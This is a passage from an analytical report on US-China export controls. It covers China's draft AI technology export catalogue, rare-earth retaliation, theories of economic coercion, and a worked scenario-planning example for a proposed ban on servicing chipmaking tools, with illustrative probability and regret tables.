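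The draft covers technology transfers but not the sale of services. A Chinese company could keep serving foreign customers through a website, an app or a programming interface, even if the model behind it were on the restricted list. But deploying that model on computers abroad would count as an export, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

Technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers is exempt. A new open-source release needs a licence, which the company would get almost automatically, but the requirement gives Beijing advance notice of the release. Chinese companies that run their own data centres abroad or have chips made there would also get near-automatic licences.

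Since October 16, before the catalogue was final, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. A consultant at Sinolytics, quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), said that this applied even to exports already under way. The public comment period closed on November 15. According to Yuyuan Tantian, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and received permission to release models openly and license them abroad within a week of the announcement. Those approvals suggest that Beijing does not want to stop ordinary exports of Chinese models.

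The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, citing AI systems that could write and modify malicious software by themselves. It also called the revision routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times said the revision was also meant to keep core technologies from leaving the country, now that China exports advanced technology as well as importing it.

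### Retaliation, protection, security or bargaining

Retaliation best explains the Micron ban. China opened the review hours after Japan announced controls on chipmaking equipment, and it chose a company whose products Chinese buyers could replace. The ban's narrow scope also fits a security concern, but nobody outside the government can assess that without technical findings. The merger delays are harder to interpret because a regulator would behave the same way whether it was retaliating, seeking leverage or merely slow.

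Protecting Chinese chipmakers explains Beijing's limits on H200 purchases better than retaliation or concern about hidden flaws in the chips. Retaliation is a weak explanation because Beijing held back purchases after Washington had relaxed its policy, and concern about flaws explains little because Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent have some of the chips. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher quoted in Technopolis News, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. The reported split between training and inference supports this view, because it lets in American chips where Chinese ones are weakest and keeps the rest of the market for Huawei and its competitors.

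Fear of dependence would lead to almost the same policy as a desire to protect Chinese chipmakers. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of China's debate over the H200, describes a worry that imports would again make Chinese AI dependent on a supply that Washington could restrict at will. The distinction matters for a forecast because a long-term American guarantee of supply would reduce the fear of dependence, if Beijing believed it, but would make Nvidia an even greater threat to Chinese chipmakers.

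ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that American rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list price. If Beijing blocks them, protection of the home market becomes the most convincing explanation for its refusal of American chips. If it lets them all in, either protection matters less than it seems or China is too short of chips to protect its market.

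The October draft looks more like security policy and protection of a technological lead than retaliation. Officials had begun work on it in the first half of 2026. In July, as Trivium China discussed at the time, the commerce ministry was reportedly talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about controls on their models. The draft also followed a summit at which the two governments agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and start talks on AI. Preventing misuse could explain the entries on agents, but those on chip design and solar power make more sense as an attempt to keep valuable technology in China.

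Bargaining remains possible, since Beijing published the draft less than four weeks before the trade truce was due to expire. It can easily soften or drop the draft, much as it suspended its October 2025 rules for the truce. The ministry's statement that the revision targets no country is weak evidence, because its gallium rules also named no country but worked as an embargo on two. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator quoted by China Money Network, warned that Washington might soon retaliate. Washington announced the remote-access rule a month later, but the timing alone cannot show that the rule was a response.

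Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence from chip purchases | Evidence from the AI technology controls |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | Refusals start after new American measures and end when Washington withdraws them | Beijing refuses licences mainly for American and allied recipients |
| Protection | Beijing admits fewer foreign chips as Chinese output grows, including chips from countries with no controls | It refuses licences for technology in which China leads, whoever the recipient is |
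| Security | Bans depend on who uses a chip and end when the maker fixes a published flaw | Decisions follow a model's data and dangerous abilities, even when its developer loses sales |
| Bargaining | Beijing releases the Hong Kong stock as part of a deal | It delays or narrows the final catalogue in return for an American concession |

More than one explanation can be true, and different ministries may have different reasons for supporting the same rule. Licence decisions by destination would be the most useful evidence on the AI controls, but China does not routinely publish them. Outsiders will probably have to infer them from which Chinese models appear abroad and how long after their release in China.

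## Predicting whether and how hard a state will retaliate

The Biden administration considered Chinese retaliation and concluded that it would hurt China more than the United States. Allen explained the reasoning in *Time* in July 2023, the month China announced its gallium and germanium licences. The administration thought it had escalation dominance, meaning that it could outdo China at every higher level of the conflict. Allen wrote that China could inflict pain, but "only by hurting themselves even more".

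### Escalation dominance in the short run and the long run

Allen's argument has three premises. The first is that other countries can replace Chinese minerals, because rare-earth ore exists in many places and aluminium and zinc producers could recover gallium and germanium. The second is that China cannot replace foreign chipmaking tools, because its own are decades behind. The third is that a mineral cut-off would make buyers in every industry doubt China as a supplier. Allen qualified the first two, writing that replacing the minerals would be much easier "even if it takes some time" and that China could not match foreign technology "at least for now".

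The claim about minerals is plausible over ten or fifteen years but wrong over one or two. The Egmont Institute's *Hall of Mirrors* estimates that opening a mine or refinery takes close to a decade, with heavy subsidies. Two years after the first controls, gallium output outside China had not grown.

The claim about chip tools has the opposite weakness, in that it was right in the short run but may not hold for ever. China still makes every advanced chip on ASML's machines. But in a study for the Dutch foreign ministry by Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues (2026), Douglas Fuller describes how Huawei is helping Chinese companies build a chip supply chain that sanctions cannot reach. He thinks the American controls may make China's chip industry more capable.

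Combs thinks mineral controls do comparatively little damage inside China, whereas tariffs hurt both sides directly. The customer losses Allen had in mind come years later, once buyers have other suppliers.

Timing matters because governments bargain over a period of months. Suppose China cuts off a mineral that buyers need three years to replace. The losses below are invented figures in billions of dollars.

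| | Each of years 1–3 | Each of years 4–10 | Ten-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 | 1 | 67 |
| China | 3 | 12 | 93 |

China could win a concession by halting exports, even though it loses more over ten years and so, on Allen's reasoning, should never start. Suppose it offers to resume exports if Washington suspends a rule, and suspending the rule would cost the United States $15 billion. Washington does better to concede unless it expects Beijing to give up within nine months, and Beijing is losing too little to be in a hurry. Once Washington concedes, China can resume exports before most of its customers have left.

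Holding out makes more sense if Washington expects Beijing to return with new demands, because five concessions of $15 billion each would cost more than ten years of holding out.

### Dependence, future conflict and networks

The economist Albert Hirschman explained this kind of leverage in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). A country has power over a trading partner because it can stop the trade. That power grows with the partner's gains from the trade and with how long and painful it would be to adjust to losing it. A forecaster who looks only at the value of trade will therefore underrate rare earths, which are cheap but slow to replace.

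*The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) added the effect of expected future conflict. The sender is the country that threatens to disrupt trade, and the target is the country whose behavior it wants to change. Each weighs conceding against what it would lose if trade stopped and neither side yielded. If they expect many more disputes, the sender is more willing to impose sanctions, even costly ones. The target is also more willing to resist, because conceding now would weaken it in the next dispute.

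| | Few future conflicts expected | Many future conflicts expected |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock costs the target far more | Significant concessions | Moderate concessions |
| Deadlock costs the target slightly more | No attempt | Minor concessions |

Two cases from the early 1990s illustrate the theory. United Nations sanctions cost Iraq about half its pre-war national product, but it still refused to give up Kuwait. Israel, an American ally, agreed in 1992 to freeze new settlements in return for $10 billion in loan guarantees, though only after an election changed its government. Drezner's earlier article, *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (1998), reports strong statistical support for the model.

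When China is the sender, the theory predicts frequent retaliation and limited gains. The 2025 truce fits the theory's cell for moderate concessions, since Washington suspended the affiliates rule but kept its main chip rules. But that is one case, and it was classified after the outcome was known. The more useful lesson is to forecast the chance of retaliation separately from the size of the concession it wins, because the same hostility can make retaliation more likely and the concession smaller.

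The chance that retaliation will win concessions also depends on the government it targets. The Egmont Institute argues that Trump, unlike Biden, had no ideological red lines on technology and that Beijing knew it. If so, China's mineral controls had a better chance of winning concessions in 2025 than in 2023, when American officials still refused to bargain over chip rules.

Hirschman and Drezner mostly consider pairs of countries, while Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, consider whole networks of trade, finance and communication, which tend to grow around a few hubs. A government with authority over a hub can cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect, or collect information about what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. To do either, the government also needs laws and agencies that can make companies at the hub obey. The European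 Union had potential leverage over SWIFT, the messaging service banks use for international payments. But EU financial regulation was so fragmented that the EU could use that leverage only when its members agreed unanimously.

Farrell and Newman warned that threatened states might themselves use network effects against their more powerful adversaries. Their early example was China's move to make its own chips after Washington cut off ZTE. They offered no precise predictions and did not foresee mineral controls. Still, anyone who read them in 2019 could have asked which hubs China controlled and whether it had the legal means to use them. China already dominated rare-earth refining, and it acquired most of the legal means from 2020 onwards.

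### A game that favours temporary restrictions

Resources for the Future's *The Strategic Game of Rare Earths* (2025) models a game between China and the rest of the world. China can export freely or restrict exports, while buyers can keep relying on China or invest in their own supply. The table ranks the outcomes for each side from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), based on the study's descriptions.

| | Buyers keep relying on China | Buyers invest |
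|---|---|---|
| China exports freely | China 3, buyers 4 | China 2, buyers 3 |
| China restricts exports | China 4, buyers 1 | China 1, buyers 2 |

If China restricts exports and buyers put off investing in alternatives, China's revenue rises, because buyers cannot cut their purchases much when the price goes up. China also gains leverage in negotiations. If buyers do invest, China loses customers and is left with idle refineries.

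Resources for the Future concludes that free exports and continued reliance are the only stable outcome when the game is played once. Under the rankings above, this holds only if China moves first and expects buyers to react. If China could count on buyers to keep relying on its exports, it would restrict them. If both sides chose at the same time, no outcome would be stable, because in each of the four outcomes, one side would do better by switching.

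The case for temporary restrictions depends on how long investment takes. Buyers can approve a refinery soon after a cut-off, but building it takes years. China gets its best outcome during those years, and it can avoid its worst outcome by resuming exports before the refinery opens.

Resuming exports also discourages further investment, because prices fall and investors doubt that prices will recover. A restriction lasting several years would bring new capacity into production, so prices could drop below their old level once China resumed exporting. Protecting new producers against that is expensive. The Pentagon guaranteed MP Materials a price about $50 per kilogram above the market price at the time.

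Repeated restrictions weaken the strategy because buyers who expect another cut-off may invest whatever the price, as insurance. The model treats all buyers as one player, but in practice each country would rather let others pay for the new refineries, which slows the response and gives China more time.

Resources for the Future published the study on October 7, 2025, two days before China announced its broadest controls so far. China suspended most of those controls within a month, which is consistent with the argument for temporary restrictions, but it kept the licensing requirements it had introduced in April.

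A licensing system gives China more choices than the two options in the game, because officials can approve applications quickly or slowly, favour some countries, and blame delays on a backlog. *China's sanctions gambit* (Bohman, Wong and Ferguson, 2025) cites reports that after the June 2025 talks in London, China agreed to ease its rare-earth curbs but limited licences to six months. China could therefore still threaten to restrict supply while exports recovered. A forecaster should expect severe shortages to be temporary and the licensing rules behind them to last much longer.

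### What the 2010 dispute with Japan taught

China had used rare earths as leverage once before. On September 7, 2010, a Chinese fishing boat collided with two Japanese coast guard vessels near islands that both countries claim. Japan arrested the captain and extended his detention on September 19. Two days later, Japanese companies reported that rare-earth shipments from China had stopped. Japan released the captain on September 25, and Chinese customs offices began clearing some shipments within days, though delays continued until mid-November.

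China never announced an embargo, and researchers still disagree about how much trade fell. Resources for the Future cites work that found minimal reductions. Some writers blame the shortages on a cut in China's export quotas that July, two months before the collision.

*Critical Mineral Export Restrictions* (Wang, Cook and Teixeira) defends the usual account of a deliberate stoppage. All 31 companies in the rare-earth trade that answered a Japanese government survey reported obstacles to exports, and industry observers had not expected producers to use up their quotas before late October. Monthly trade figures can miss a stoppage of a week or two, and a rise in price can mask a fall in tonnage. A deliberate but brief stoppage explains this evidence better than the quotas do, although nobody has established its size.

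The pressure may have worked, since Japan freed the captain four days after rare earth shipments stopped. But China had also detained four Japanese citizens and suspended official exchanges, so the release cannot be attributed to the rare earth cutoff alone.

China's leverage weakened over the following years. By October 3 Japan was negotiating with Mongolia over new mines, and within months it was exploring projects with the United States in California, Australia and Indonesia. Bohman and colleagues describe a decade of diversification that significantly reduced Japan's dependence on China. Alfaro and colleagues showed that manufacturers elsewhere found ways to reduce or eliminate their use of rare earths.

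This episode was easy to misread before 2025. Buyers adapted, but slowly and incompletely, and China still refined more than 90% of the world's rare earths in 2023, thirteen years after the dispute. The episode therefore supported Allen's view of the long run, but it gave little reason to think that a carmaker with a few weeks' stock of magnets could withstand a cutoff.

The backlash also seemed to have made Beijing more cautious, which Bohman and colleagues suggest as one reason China restricted so few exports before 2023. But that caution depends on China expecting restraint to preserve its position. Once the United States and others are paying for new mines and refineries anyway, restraint protects less, and China has a reason to use its leverage before it disappears. The Egmont Institute makes this argument about October 2025. Diversification can therefore reduce the long-run threat while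 making retaliation more likely in the next few years.

### Why early restraint was weak evidence

China did little in public for several months after the October 2022 chip rules. It was still building the legal system it would later use to retaliate, so its inaction may not have meant it was unwilling.

Kumar (2026), in *China is Armed for an Age of Protracted Economic Warfare*, traces that system to the National Security Law of 2015. The Diplomat (2025) dates the main construction to four measures:

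- **The unreliable entity list (September 2020)** lets China restrict trade and investment by foreign companies that it considers harmful to its interests.
- **The Export Control Law (in force December 2020)** allows not only retaliation but also temporary controls of up to two years on goods that are on no control list, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *China moves to tighten export restrictions*.
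- **The blocking rules (January 2021)** let the commerce ministry forbid compliance with specified foreign sanctions.
- **The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (June 2021)** allows asset freezes and bans on doing business with people in China. As the law firm Pinsent Masons explains, these measures can extend to a target's executives and their families.

In late 2024, new Chinese regulations put controls on dual-use goods under a single list. They took effect on December 1, according to Chambers' *Sanctions 2025* (2025). Two days later, China announced its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States.

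China gained more powers in 2026. CTILS's *China's Export Control and Counter-Sanctions Regime* (2026), a review by a Chinese lawyer, describes a revised Foreign Trade Law and a regulation against foreign extraterritorial rules, under which China can put foreign organisations on a "malicious entity list". The table shows how soon China used some of these powers. The date for the Nuctech case comes from Mondaq.

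| Legal power | Start | Notable early use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Law | December 1, 2020 | Gallium and germanium licences, July 3, 2023 | 31 months |
| Dual-use regulations | December 1, 2024 | Mineral ban on the US, December 3, 2024 | 2 days |
| Revised Foreign Trade Law | March 1, 2026 | Security investigation of imported printers and copiers, August 5, 2026 | 5 months |
| Regulation on extraterritorial rules | April 7, 2026 | Finding against an EU investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese scanner maker, May 15, 2026 | 5 weeks |

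Bohman and colleagues call China's approach a "two-step" method. China first creates the legal basis for a restriction, then activates it when tensions rise. For gallium, it introduced licences in 2023 and a ban in 2024. The licence applications also gave officials information about buyers and uses, much like Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect. In a database of more than 200 Chinese sanctions since 2010, Bohman and colleagues find that openly declared measures overtook informal ones in 2023.

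A hypothetical example shows how little the early absence of Chinese mineral controls should have changed a forecast. Suppose that in October 2022 a forecaster thought China was equally likely to be unwilling to restrict minerals or to be willing but still preparing. An unwilling government would certainly impose no controls over the next eight months, while one that was still preparing would have a 70% chance of imposing none. Eight months without controls would then raise the probability that China was unwilling from 50% to only 59%. A forecaster who ignored the need for preparation, and gave a willing government a 20% chance of imposing no controls in that time, would have raised it to 83%.

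The laws were weak evidence of what China would do with them. Every large economy needs export controls to stop the spread of weapons, and Combs thinks China arguably kept a fragmented system for too long. Qiao-Franco and colleagues conclude that the framework exists mainly for deterrence and coercion in economic warfare, but they wrote after China had used it repeatedly. In 2021 the new laws justified giving mineral controls a non-negligible probability, but not yet predicting that China would impose them.

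### How quickly China responds

In the CSIS study *The Hidden Risk of Rising U.S.-PRC Tensions*, Luck and Gray pair American and Chinese measures in four cases between August 2020 and February 2025, and report that China often retaliated within days. Exact dates for the first five rows below come from Combs's timeline, those for the sixth from the Egmont Institute, and those for the last from CTILS.

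| Foreign measure | Chinese response | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch limits on chipmaking machines, June 30, 2023 | Gallium and germanium licences | 3 days |
| US chip rules, October 17, 2023 | Graphite licences | 3 days |
| US memory and equipment rules, December 2, 2024 | Ban on mineral sales to the US | 1 day |
| US 10% tariff, February 1, 2025 | Licences for tungsten and four other minerals | 3 days |
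| US global tariffs, April 2, 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | 2 days |
| US affiliates rule, September 29, 2025 | Rare-earth and other controls | 10 days |
| EU sanctions over Russia, July 23, 2026 | Export restrictions on 14 EU organisations | About 1 day |

The median lag is three days, but measuring each lag requires deciding which action the response was for. China announced its gallium controls 94 days after Japan announced its equipment controls and 269 days after the October 2022 US chip rules. Using the 269-day lag leaves the median at three days but raises the average from about three days to 41. This may be why CTILS describes earlier Chinese responses as taking weeks or months, while Luck and Gray describe them as swift.

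Ministries can't write a complex control in a day or two, so a short lag between a foreign measure and a complex counter-control is a sign that the control was prepared in advance. Combs believes China probably prepared its recent controls this way and waited for an occasion to impose them. A short lag doesn't show whether China would eventually have imposed the control without the foreign measure.

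More seriously, researchers found these cases by starting from Chinese responses and looking back for a cause, so the sample can show how fast China retaliates when it does, but not how often. Washington added 264 Chinese companies to its Entity List in 2024, but Combs's timeline contains only two new Chinese mineral controls that year. One of them, on antimony, was not a response to any particular measure. China responded to the American rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips with a threat, then extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban a week later.

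The lags are still useful for estimating whether retaliation is yet to come when a new measure has drawn no response. Suppose China has a 40% chance of retaliating, and 90% of its retaliation comes within two weeks. If two weeks pass without retaliation, the chance that it is still to come falls to about 6%. The 90% is the weak point of that calculation, because a slow response is harder to connect to its cause and so less likely to appear in the data.

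### How hard China hits back

Combs expects China to keep trying to match both the type of foreign measures and the harm they do, as it did in April 2025. China is also more likely to choose goods whose market it dominates, and it accepts some damage to its own economy only when the threat is serious.

The severity of China's past retaliation was a poor guide to its later response once its available tools had changed. Bohman and colleagues report that in the 2018 trade war China responded with five rounds of tariffs and a few cautious, undeclared steps such as extra customs checks. In February and March 2025 it again kept its tariffs low, at 10–15% on American energy and farm goods, but added mineral licences and sanctions on American companies. In April it matched Washington's 34% tariff and restricted rare earths, and the restrictions stopped factories. A forecaster relying on 2018 would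 have been roughly right about the tariffs but missed the rare earth restrictions.

A state can continue smaller retaliatory measures while its larger ones are on hold. In June 2026, during the truce, China put ten American companies on its export control list and barred 46 from government procurement (Seth, 2026, *US-China rare earth clash 2.0*). A forecast needs a separate estimate for each level of severity, because a single probability of "retaliation" would combine measures like these with a rare-earth cut-off, which is far more severe.

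### Indicators to watch

Several public signs preceded Chinese controls by weeks or months. None is reliable alone, and most also have innocent explanations.

| Indicator | Earlier example | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| New legal powers | China published its dual-use regulations six weeks before the December 2024 mineral ban | Better evidence of how fast China can act than of whether it will |
| Commerce ministry warnings | A public warning about mineral controls came 19 days before those of February 2025 | Some threats lead to nothing |
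| Unusual official meetings | China consulted Japan and South Korea about its export controls in the weeks before the December 2024 ban | Such talks can also be routine |
| Speed and length of export licences | Officials had approved few rare-earth applications by early June 2025 | A backlog looks the same from outside |
| Supply outside China | Japan began seeking new mines within weeks in 2010 | New supply weakens future threats but may hasten their use |
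| Expiry dates of suspensions | China extended two suspensions in November 2026, each by two months | Short extensions can keep up pressure as well as goodwill |

The size of the foreign measure also helps predict retaliation. It depends on how many Chinese organisations the measure affects and how easily they can find another supplier. The affiliates rule extended restrictions to thousands of companies, although it looked like a technical change to ownership thresholds. A forecaster who judged it by the attention it received in Washington would have expected much milder retaliation.

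Anyone tracking these signs should also record the foreign measures that China does not respond to, because even a long list of quick responses is not enough on its own to estimate the probability of another.

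## Designing scenario sets that include retaliation and escalation

A scenario set is a group of different futures against which someone tests one policy. To include retaliation, a forecaster has to choose which responses to follow, how far to follow them and how likely each one is. These steps do that in order:

1. State the control exactly, and predict its effect on the rival's capability, the denying side's costs and how long the policy will last.
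2. List the measures the rival could take, working from its laws and its position in each market.
3. For each measure, write down what would trigger it, how soon it could start, what it would cost the rival and how easily the rival could reverse it.
4. Add the denying side's reply.
5. Add the third countries that could help, resist or suffer.
6. Decide in advance where to stop following the exchange.
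7. Give each branch a probability, or a range, that depends on what came before it.
8. Keep the fixed-policy forecast beside the scenarios, labelled as a baseline.

The example throughout is a ban on servicing foreign chipmaking tools already in China. The ban comes from the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress.

### The servicing ban and its baseline

Advanced chipmaking tools need constant maintenance. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff in Chinese factories to calibrate machines and replace parts. American toolmakers are already barred from doing this work in China's advanced factories.

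The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), offered in committee in April 2026, gives allies 240 days to adopt matching controls, with one possible 60-day extension. If they have not all done so by then, the U.S. government must itself require licences for servicing at key Chinese factories. The law would expire after five years. On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a group of chip-control bills that committee members want in the year-end defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

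For simplicity, the ban in the example takes effect as soon as Washington adopts it. The capability prediction covers how much advanced chipmaking China loses over the law's five years. The cost prediction covers losses to the United States and its allies, and the duration prediction covers how long Washington keeps enforcing the ban.

FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that supports the bill, offers something close to a fixed-policy baseline. It argues that ending servicing and tightening sales could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect the machines to stop working within one year, but also that most of the engineers who service them are Chinese and would stay in China, and that Chinese companies could supply some of the parts. In its view, lithography machines would be the hardest to keep running. The scenarios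 include these adaptations, which a fixed-policy baseline leaves out.

### Listing what Beijing could do

Chinese law is a good place to start the list of retaliatory measures, because it shows which ones Beijing could take quickly. In April 2026 China issued Order No. 834, a supply-chain security regulation. It authorises legal action against companies that the authorities think are harming Chinese supply chains, according to The Next Web's *China sharpens criticism of US chip-equipment bill as Trump arrives in Beijing*. Beijing could use it against a toolmaker that withdraws its engineers, so ASML might have to break either American or Chinese law.

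Past threats help scenario writers choose what triggers retaliation. In 2024 Chinese officials repeatedly threatened Japan with severe retaliation if it further restricted sales and servicing of chipmaking tools, Fortune (2024) reported. Toyota privately warned the Japanese government that China might cut off minerals that carmakers need.

A forecaster should also list milder responses. In August 2026 China answered American measures on telecoms and Xinjiang by investigating imported printers and copiers, tightening controls on drone exports to the United States and penalising seven American organisations, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out countermeasures against U.S. restrictive measures* (2026). Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry called this response "generally restrained" and threatened further measures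 if Washington added restrictions.

The entries in this table are judgements based on how China has behaved since 2023.

| Measure | Likely trigger | Delay | Cost to China | Reversal | Prediction it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace foreign engineers and parts | Passage of the bill | Months to years | More breakdowns at first | Hard, because the skills remain | Capability |
| Make factories buy more Chinese tools | Already under way | Years | Lower output in the meantime | Hard | Capability |
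| Blacklist a few foreign companies | Passage of the bill | Days | Small | Easy | Costs |
| Prosecute toolmakers that stop servicing | Withdrawal of their engineers | Weeks | Fewer foreign tools and parts | Moderate | Costs |
| Stop mineral exports to the United States | Start of the ban | Days | Small at first, then lost customers | Easy | Costs and duration |
| Extend the cut-off to Japan and the Netherlands | Allied enforcement | Days | More lost customers | Easy | Costs and duration |

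Because Beijing can tighten or loosen export licences country by country, a forecaster could write dozens of slightly different cut-offs.

The last column helps keep the list short, because measures that change the same prediction by a similar amount can share a scenario. It makes little difference whether Beijing blacklists seven companies or fourteen, since both cost little and neither is likely to change what Washington does. A separate scenario is worth adding if it could change which policy looks best.

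### Assumption-based planning

The research institute RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when planners could no longer rely on one most likely future. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) start from an existing plan and identify its assumptions. An assumption is important if the organisation would have to change the plan significantly if it turned out to be false. Planners then look for events that could plausibly make an important assumption false within the planning period.

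The case for a servicing ban rests on at least four such assumptions:

- Chinese factories cannot keep the tools running without foreign help.
- The Netherlands and Japan will enforce the ban.
- Washington will keep it in force.
- China will keep selling minerals.

One assumption can fail in several ways. Beijing might stop selling minerals because of the ban or because of a different dispute, and counting these separately brings the total to five possible failures. These could occur in 31 combinations, since *M* failures have 2^*M* − 1. Dewar and colleagues recommend studying each failure separately and adding a combination only if it clearly has distinctive effects. They advise using three to six future worlds.

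The method then produces three kinds of output. Signposts are events that show an assumption is weakening, like the indicators of retaliation discussed earlier. Shaping actions are meant to keep the assumption true, for example by agreeing the ban with the Dutch before passing it. Hedging actions, such as buying minerals in advance, prepare for the possibility that it fails.

Planners decide whether an action can wait by asking how soon a planning assumption might fail, how much warning they would get and how long the action would take to work. China has usually announced its mineral controls within days of a foreign measure, but a large stockpile could take a year to build, so a government that wants one has to start before it sees any sign of a cut-off.

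Hedging can also backfire. Dewar and colleagues compare it to backing away from a wild animal to get a head start, which may invite the attack. A government that suddenly buys large amounts of rare earths from China would reveal its plans to the Chinese officials who decide on export licences.

### Replies, third countries and a place to stop

Washington could answer retaliation by holding firm, making a deal or adding controls. In 2025 it traded away rules that the executive branch had issued. A law is harder to trade away, and ChinaTalk suggests that this would help American negotiators, who could tell Beijing that they had no power to change it. But ChinaTalk also expects the administration to find some room to bargain over how strictly it enforces the law. In the example, a deal therefore means that Washington stops enforcing the ban without repealing it.

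Allies could weaken the ban even if China doesn't retaliate. On November 30, 2026, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the bill, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The Dutch have a lot to lose, since China accounted for 27% of the 2025 revenue of ASML, a Dutch chip-equipment maker, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, or 33% according to The Next Web.

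Allies have also openly defied American controls before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered European subsidiaries of American companies to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk calls the comparison imperfect, since the Netherlands and Japan have already accepted some American authority over chip tools.

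The baseline should also include costs that don't depend on Chinese policy and would arise even if every government behaved as Washington wished. For example, China's main memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, rely heavily on ASML's machines, and CSIS warns that disrupting the two companies would raise memory prices everywhere during a severe shortage.

The example stops after two rounds. In round one, Beijing and the allies respond to the ban. In round two, Washington replies and Beijing makes one more move. Washington can then decide again based on what has happened, so guesses about a fifth or sixth move are unlikely to affect its first decision. A forecaster should follow a branch further only if a later move could change that first decision, for example by causing irreversible damage.

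### Five scenarios

Every probability and dollar figure in the rest of the example is illustrative. None is an estimate of what the real bill would do.

| Scenario | Round one | Round two | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restraint | Beijing penalises a few companies; Chinese engineers take over servicing | Neither side goes further | 35% |
| 2. Partial compliance | As in 1, but the Dutch and Japanese enforce the ban loosely | Washington tolerates the gaps | 20% |
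| 3. Cut-off and deal | Beijing stops mineral exports to the United States | Washington gives up the ban after a year, unless it has a stockpile; if it holds out, Beijing resumes exports | 20% |
| 4. Escalation | Beijing stops mineral exports to the United States | Washington adds controls; Beijing extends the cut-off to Japan and the Netherlands | 10% |
| 5. Unrelated dispute | As in 1 | Beijing stops mineral exports over tariffs or Taiwan, as it would have done without the ban | 15% |

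The probabilities for scenarios 3 and 4 come from two simpler judgements. Beijing has a 30% chance of answering the ban with a cut-off, and a cut-off has a one-in-three chance of escalating. That gives escalation a probability of 30% × 1/3, or 10%, and leaves 20% for a deal.

Each scenario specifies Beijing's response function, which is what Beijing would do under each policy Washington might choose, including a ban on servicing. If Washington does nothing, Beijing does not retaliate in scenarios 1 to 4, but the cut-off in scenario 5 still happens. If the scenarios didn't cover every policy, someone might compare a ban under a hostile Beijing with inaction under a friendly one.

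### Comparing three policies

Washington can ban servicing now, spend a year stockpiling minerals and then ban it, or not act. The comparison uses these illustrative assumptions:

- A year in which the ban works fully is worth $10 billion to the United States and its allies, after subtracting their toolmakers' lost sales.
- Chinese engineers and parts reduce the ban's effect from 100% in the first year to 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% in the following years. The total is equivalent to three full years.
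- Loose allied enforcement halves that effect.
- The stockpile costs $5 billion. China uses the year's delay to prepare, so the ban starts at 80% and adds up to two full years.
- Limited retaliation costs $2 billion. A mineral cut-off costs $30 billion, or $10 billion with a stockpile. Escalation costs $90 billion, or $45 billion with a stockpile that runs out.

In scenario 1, for instance, acting now yields three years at $10 billion minus $2 billion, which is $28 billion.

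| Illustrative result, $ billion | Act now | Stockpile first | Do not act |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Baseline: fixed Chinese policy* | *50* | *35* | *0* |
| 1. Restraint | 28 | 13 | 0 |
| 2. Partial compliance | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| 3. Cut-off and deal | −20 | 5 | 0 |
| 4. Escalation | −60 | −30 | 0 |
| 5. Unrelated dispute | −2 | 3 | −30 |

A policy's regret in a scenario is how much worse it does than the best policy for that scenario. In scenario 3, the best policy is to stockpile first, which yields $5 billion. Acting now loses $20 billion, so its regret is $25 billion.

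| Illustrative regret, $ billion | Act now | Stockpile first | Do not act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restraint | 0 | 15 | 28 |
| 2. Partial compliance | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| 3. Cut-off and deal | 25 | 0 | 5 |
| 4. Escalation | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| 5. Unrelated dispute | 5 | 0 | 33 |
| **Largest regret** | **60** | **30** | **33** |

Acting now is the best option in the baseline by a wide margin. Across all five scenarios, stockpiling first has the smallest maximum regret, but only narrowly. It also has the highest probability-weighted average, at $3.6 billion, compared with $2.1 billion for acting now and a loss of $4.5 billion for not acting.

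Scenario 5 belongs in the set even though its dispute has nothing to do with chips. Without it, the largest regret from not acting would fall to $28 billion, and not acting would become the most cautious choice. Scenario 2 is less useful for the decision, because stockpiling first would still be best on both measures if it were merged with scenario 1. Scenario 2 is worth keeping only for the capability prediction, because loose enforcement halves what the ban denies China.

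This result depends on building the stockpile, and Chinese licensing has already made it hard to rebuild stocks of gallium. If Beijing refuses licences as soon as Washington starts buying, the money goes unspent, the ban starts a year late, and waiting is worse than acting now in all five scenarios. Before choosing to wait, an official would need to know whether recyclers or producers outside China could supply the minerals.

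### Robust decision making

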